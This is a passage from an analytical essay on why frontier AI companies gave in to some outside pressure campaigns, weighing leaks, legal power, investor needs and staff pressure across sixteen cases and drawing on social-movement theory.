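It clearly helps if a demand is easy to meet, but that isn't enough. Meta could publish a whistleblowing policy with almost no effort, and Hassabis could just as easily make the conditional promise that Trazzi went on hunger strike to get. Both demands failed because refusing them was even easier.

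Leaked documents helped most when a company would otherwise have denied the problem or blamed a malfunction. Nobody needed leaks to show that GPT-4o had disappeared or that Google's safety report was missing. Musk obtained far more internal documents than Piper did, but they came out too late to help the attorneys general and didn't win him his case.

Legal power explains the most durable concession, OpenAI's agreement with California, which the company can't end alone. Pi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing Anthropic with Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. Authors whose books Anthropic had copied won a $1.5 billion settlement under US copyright law, and Anthropic had to destroy pirated datasets. European regulators fined Clearview repeatedly, but the company has no offices or assets in Europe and has largely avoided paying. But even strong legal power achieves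 little unless someone uses it. Bonta could have sued over GPT-5.3-Codex but took no public action, and OpenAI conceded nothing.

OpenAI's need for private investment explains its concessions better than its approaching share sale does. In 2025, investors had made their money conditional on a restructuring that the attorneys general could delay. OpenAI made most of its concessions before it filed to sell shares in 2026, and by Bonta's account, it stonewalled his investigation even after filing.

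Staff put pressure on their companies in three of the successful cases: the exit terms, the Pentagon contract and Project Maven. Employees are hard to replace, and they can tell quickly whether managers have kept a promise. But Meta, xAI and Character.AI changed their products without any known staff revolt, so staff pressure isn't necessary for success. It also depends on what employees care about. OpenAI's staff all stood to benefit from better exit terms, while a pause in training would have interrupted their own work.

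### When a company accepts the harm

The inequality seems to fail in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits, even though dropping them would have lost it little money and it believed that refusing could cost it billions of dollars. The inequality would fit this case if employees' anger, the loss of trust or Amodei's conscience counted as costs of yielding. But if any motive can count as a cost, the inequality can't predict what a developer will do, because it would fit every outcome.

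Political scientists have had the same difficulty with a related theory by Joseph Luders, which compares how much a movement's disruption would hurt its target with how much conceding would. If only disruption would hurt, the target gives in. If only conceding would hurt, it resists. If both would, it alternates between token concessions, negotiation and repression. In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio tested this on Northern Ireland's government in 1968 and found that William Craig, the home affairs minister, didn't fit. He stood to lose heavily either way, so he should have wavered, but he opposed the civil rights movement even when he lost his post over it. Turner and De Fazio concluded that ideology and emotion matter as well as rational calculation. Amodei's reasons were very different from Craig's, but he too seems to have accepted a heavy loss for something he believed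 in.

### Limits of the comparison

Sixteen cases are too few for statistical analysis, and eight of them are disputes with OpenAI alone. A pattern in those eight may reflect how Altman responds to criticism more than how frontier developers behave. Knowing that a company met a demand also makes it tempting to rate that demand as easy to meet.

Campaigners are selective about their targets. In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists prefer companies that are likely to respond, and make larger demands of them. A company can therefore benefit from seeming stubborn. xAI often ignores reporters' questions, which may discourage some campaigners from targeting it. The table can't show this effect because it includes only campaigns that were started.

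In most of the cases, several people were pressing the company at once, so assigning each case one main lever makes the causes look more separate than they were. The cases are also limited to those that made the news. Pi and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their sample, which they drew from public sources. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most of what outsiders know about developers' practices is information the developers chose to disclose. Outsiders may therefore never learn of concessions that developers made in private.

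Baron compares activism to the president's veto, which influences many bills without being used, because Congress changes them in advance. Developers may similarly have dropped contract terms or delayed releases because they saw OpenAI get into trouble. Anthropic's quiet removal of non-disparagement terms in June 2024 looks like an example.
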